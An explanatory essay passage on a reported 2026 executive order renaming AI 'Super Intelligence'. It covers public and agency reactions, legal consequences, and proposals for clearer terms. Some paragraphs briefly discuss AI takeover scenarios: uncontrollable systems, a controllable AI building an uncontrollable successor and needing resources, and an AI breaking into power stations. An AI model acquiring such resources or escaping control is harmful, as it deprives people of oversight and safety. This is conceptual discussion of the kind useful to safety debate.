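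The order gives the new name to every AI system, but its reasons for the change concern much more capable systems than its definition requires. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order as saying that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence, which may be a reason to rename those systems. In December, Trump called SI "a much more accurate term". An opinion article in Tom's Guide, *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, objects that people should expect evidence before they accept the upgrade from "AI" to "superintelligence". But evidence about ability is irrelevant to the order's definition, which even a very weak AI system meets.

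Other objections are about what the word should be used for. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Litt (2026) argues in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* that people talking about AI already put far too much emphasis on "intelligence" and far too little on "artifice".

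The argument over the new label is easier to understand as one about attitudes to AI than about what it can do. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the label as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to change the narrative about AI. The marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé sees genuine concern at the White House that a backlash against AI and data centres could hurt economic growth and help China, according to eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026). People who disagree about whether the public should be more enthusiastic about AI have a real dispute, even if they agree about what every system can do.

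Agencies have mostly complied, but not consistently. Giella found a State Department page that called an initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. In another case, correcting the term changed neither the question nor the answer. During a nationwide halt to flights in November, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that Mullin first reminded the reporter to say "SI" and then said that nobody could rule anything out.

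The new usage makes misunderstandings more likely. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, has warned about superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science. Someone who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence might think he wants to ban the department's projects, but he is using the word in another sense. The industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order capitalises it and writes it as two, but both sound the same in speech.

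The renaming could eventually affect what the law covers. Stanciuc reports that the order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. If Congress adopted a definition that required high ability, duties that now apply to AI in general might no longer apply to simpler systems.

### Proposals for clearer terms

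Lieu would reserve the word "superintelligence" for very capable systems. Others think it is a mistake to defend a simple, attractive word that so many people want to use more loosely. Some who worry about an AI takeover suggest "overwhelming superintelligence" for a system that could outthink humanity as a whole. Its clumsiness may help, because few people will want to borrow the phrase for casual use or advertising.

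The new term also has problems. Whether a system is overwhelming depends partly on how well people have prepared, so the same AI might overwhelm a world with poor computer security but not one with strong defences. The term can also blur the difference between an AI that people cannot control and one that they can control but that could soon build an uncontrollable successor. People would need to stop the second kind from getting the resources to do so. An alternative term, "takeover-capable AI", describes the concern more directly and does not imply that a machine has to be smarter than everyone to take over.

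Chalmers recommends asking what roles people want a concept to play, and then looking for whatever can play each role. He would not expect to find a single correct definition. A machine's lead over people in nearly every domain might mark the point at which they have no important advantage left, while a narrower set of abilities might mark the point at which it could overpower them. Different concepts may therefore be useful for different purposes, and it matters little which one is called "superintelligence".

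Aguilera Briones develops a similar idea in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. It draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's notion of *explication*, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one for a particular purpose. Instead of asking what AGI really means, Aguilera Briones asks what an AGI concept would have to do and which definitions could do it. The proposed framework scores each definition on five criteria and then examines who has authority over it:

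- Who wrote the definition?
- Who benefits from a particular verdict?
- Who certifies that a system meets it?
- Can outsiders check the result?
- Who may revise it?

These questions are necessary because a precise definition can still serve the interests of whoever wrote it. Aguilera Briones compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. The standard might be technically excellent, but the public would have good reason to want an independent review.

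The executive order raises several of the same concerns. Stanciuc reports that a page Trump posted from the document is signed by leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and that the only consultation the order cites is the online poll. But certification is hardly an issue, because the order's definition has no threshold of ability to certify.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions of intelligence involve value judgments, because whoever writes one has to decide which abilities count. They want a wider range of people to take part in those decisions. Aguilera Briones agrees that values are involved and compares "intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called *essentially contested concepts*, such as art and democracy. These words combine description with praise, so people may keep disagreeing about how to apply them no matter how much evidence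 they share.

The argument is stronger against general definitions than against narrow thresholds. A rule about AI that can break into power stations also reflects a value judgement, that such break-ins are bad, but few people dispute that judgement. Examiners with very different values could still agree on whether a model had broken into a test network.
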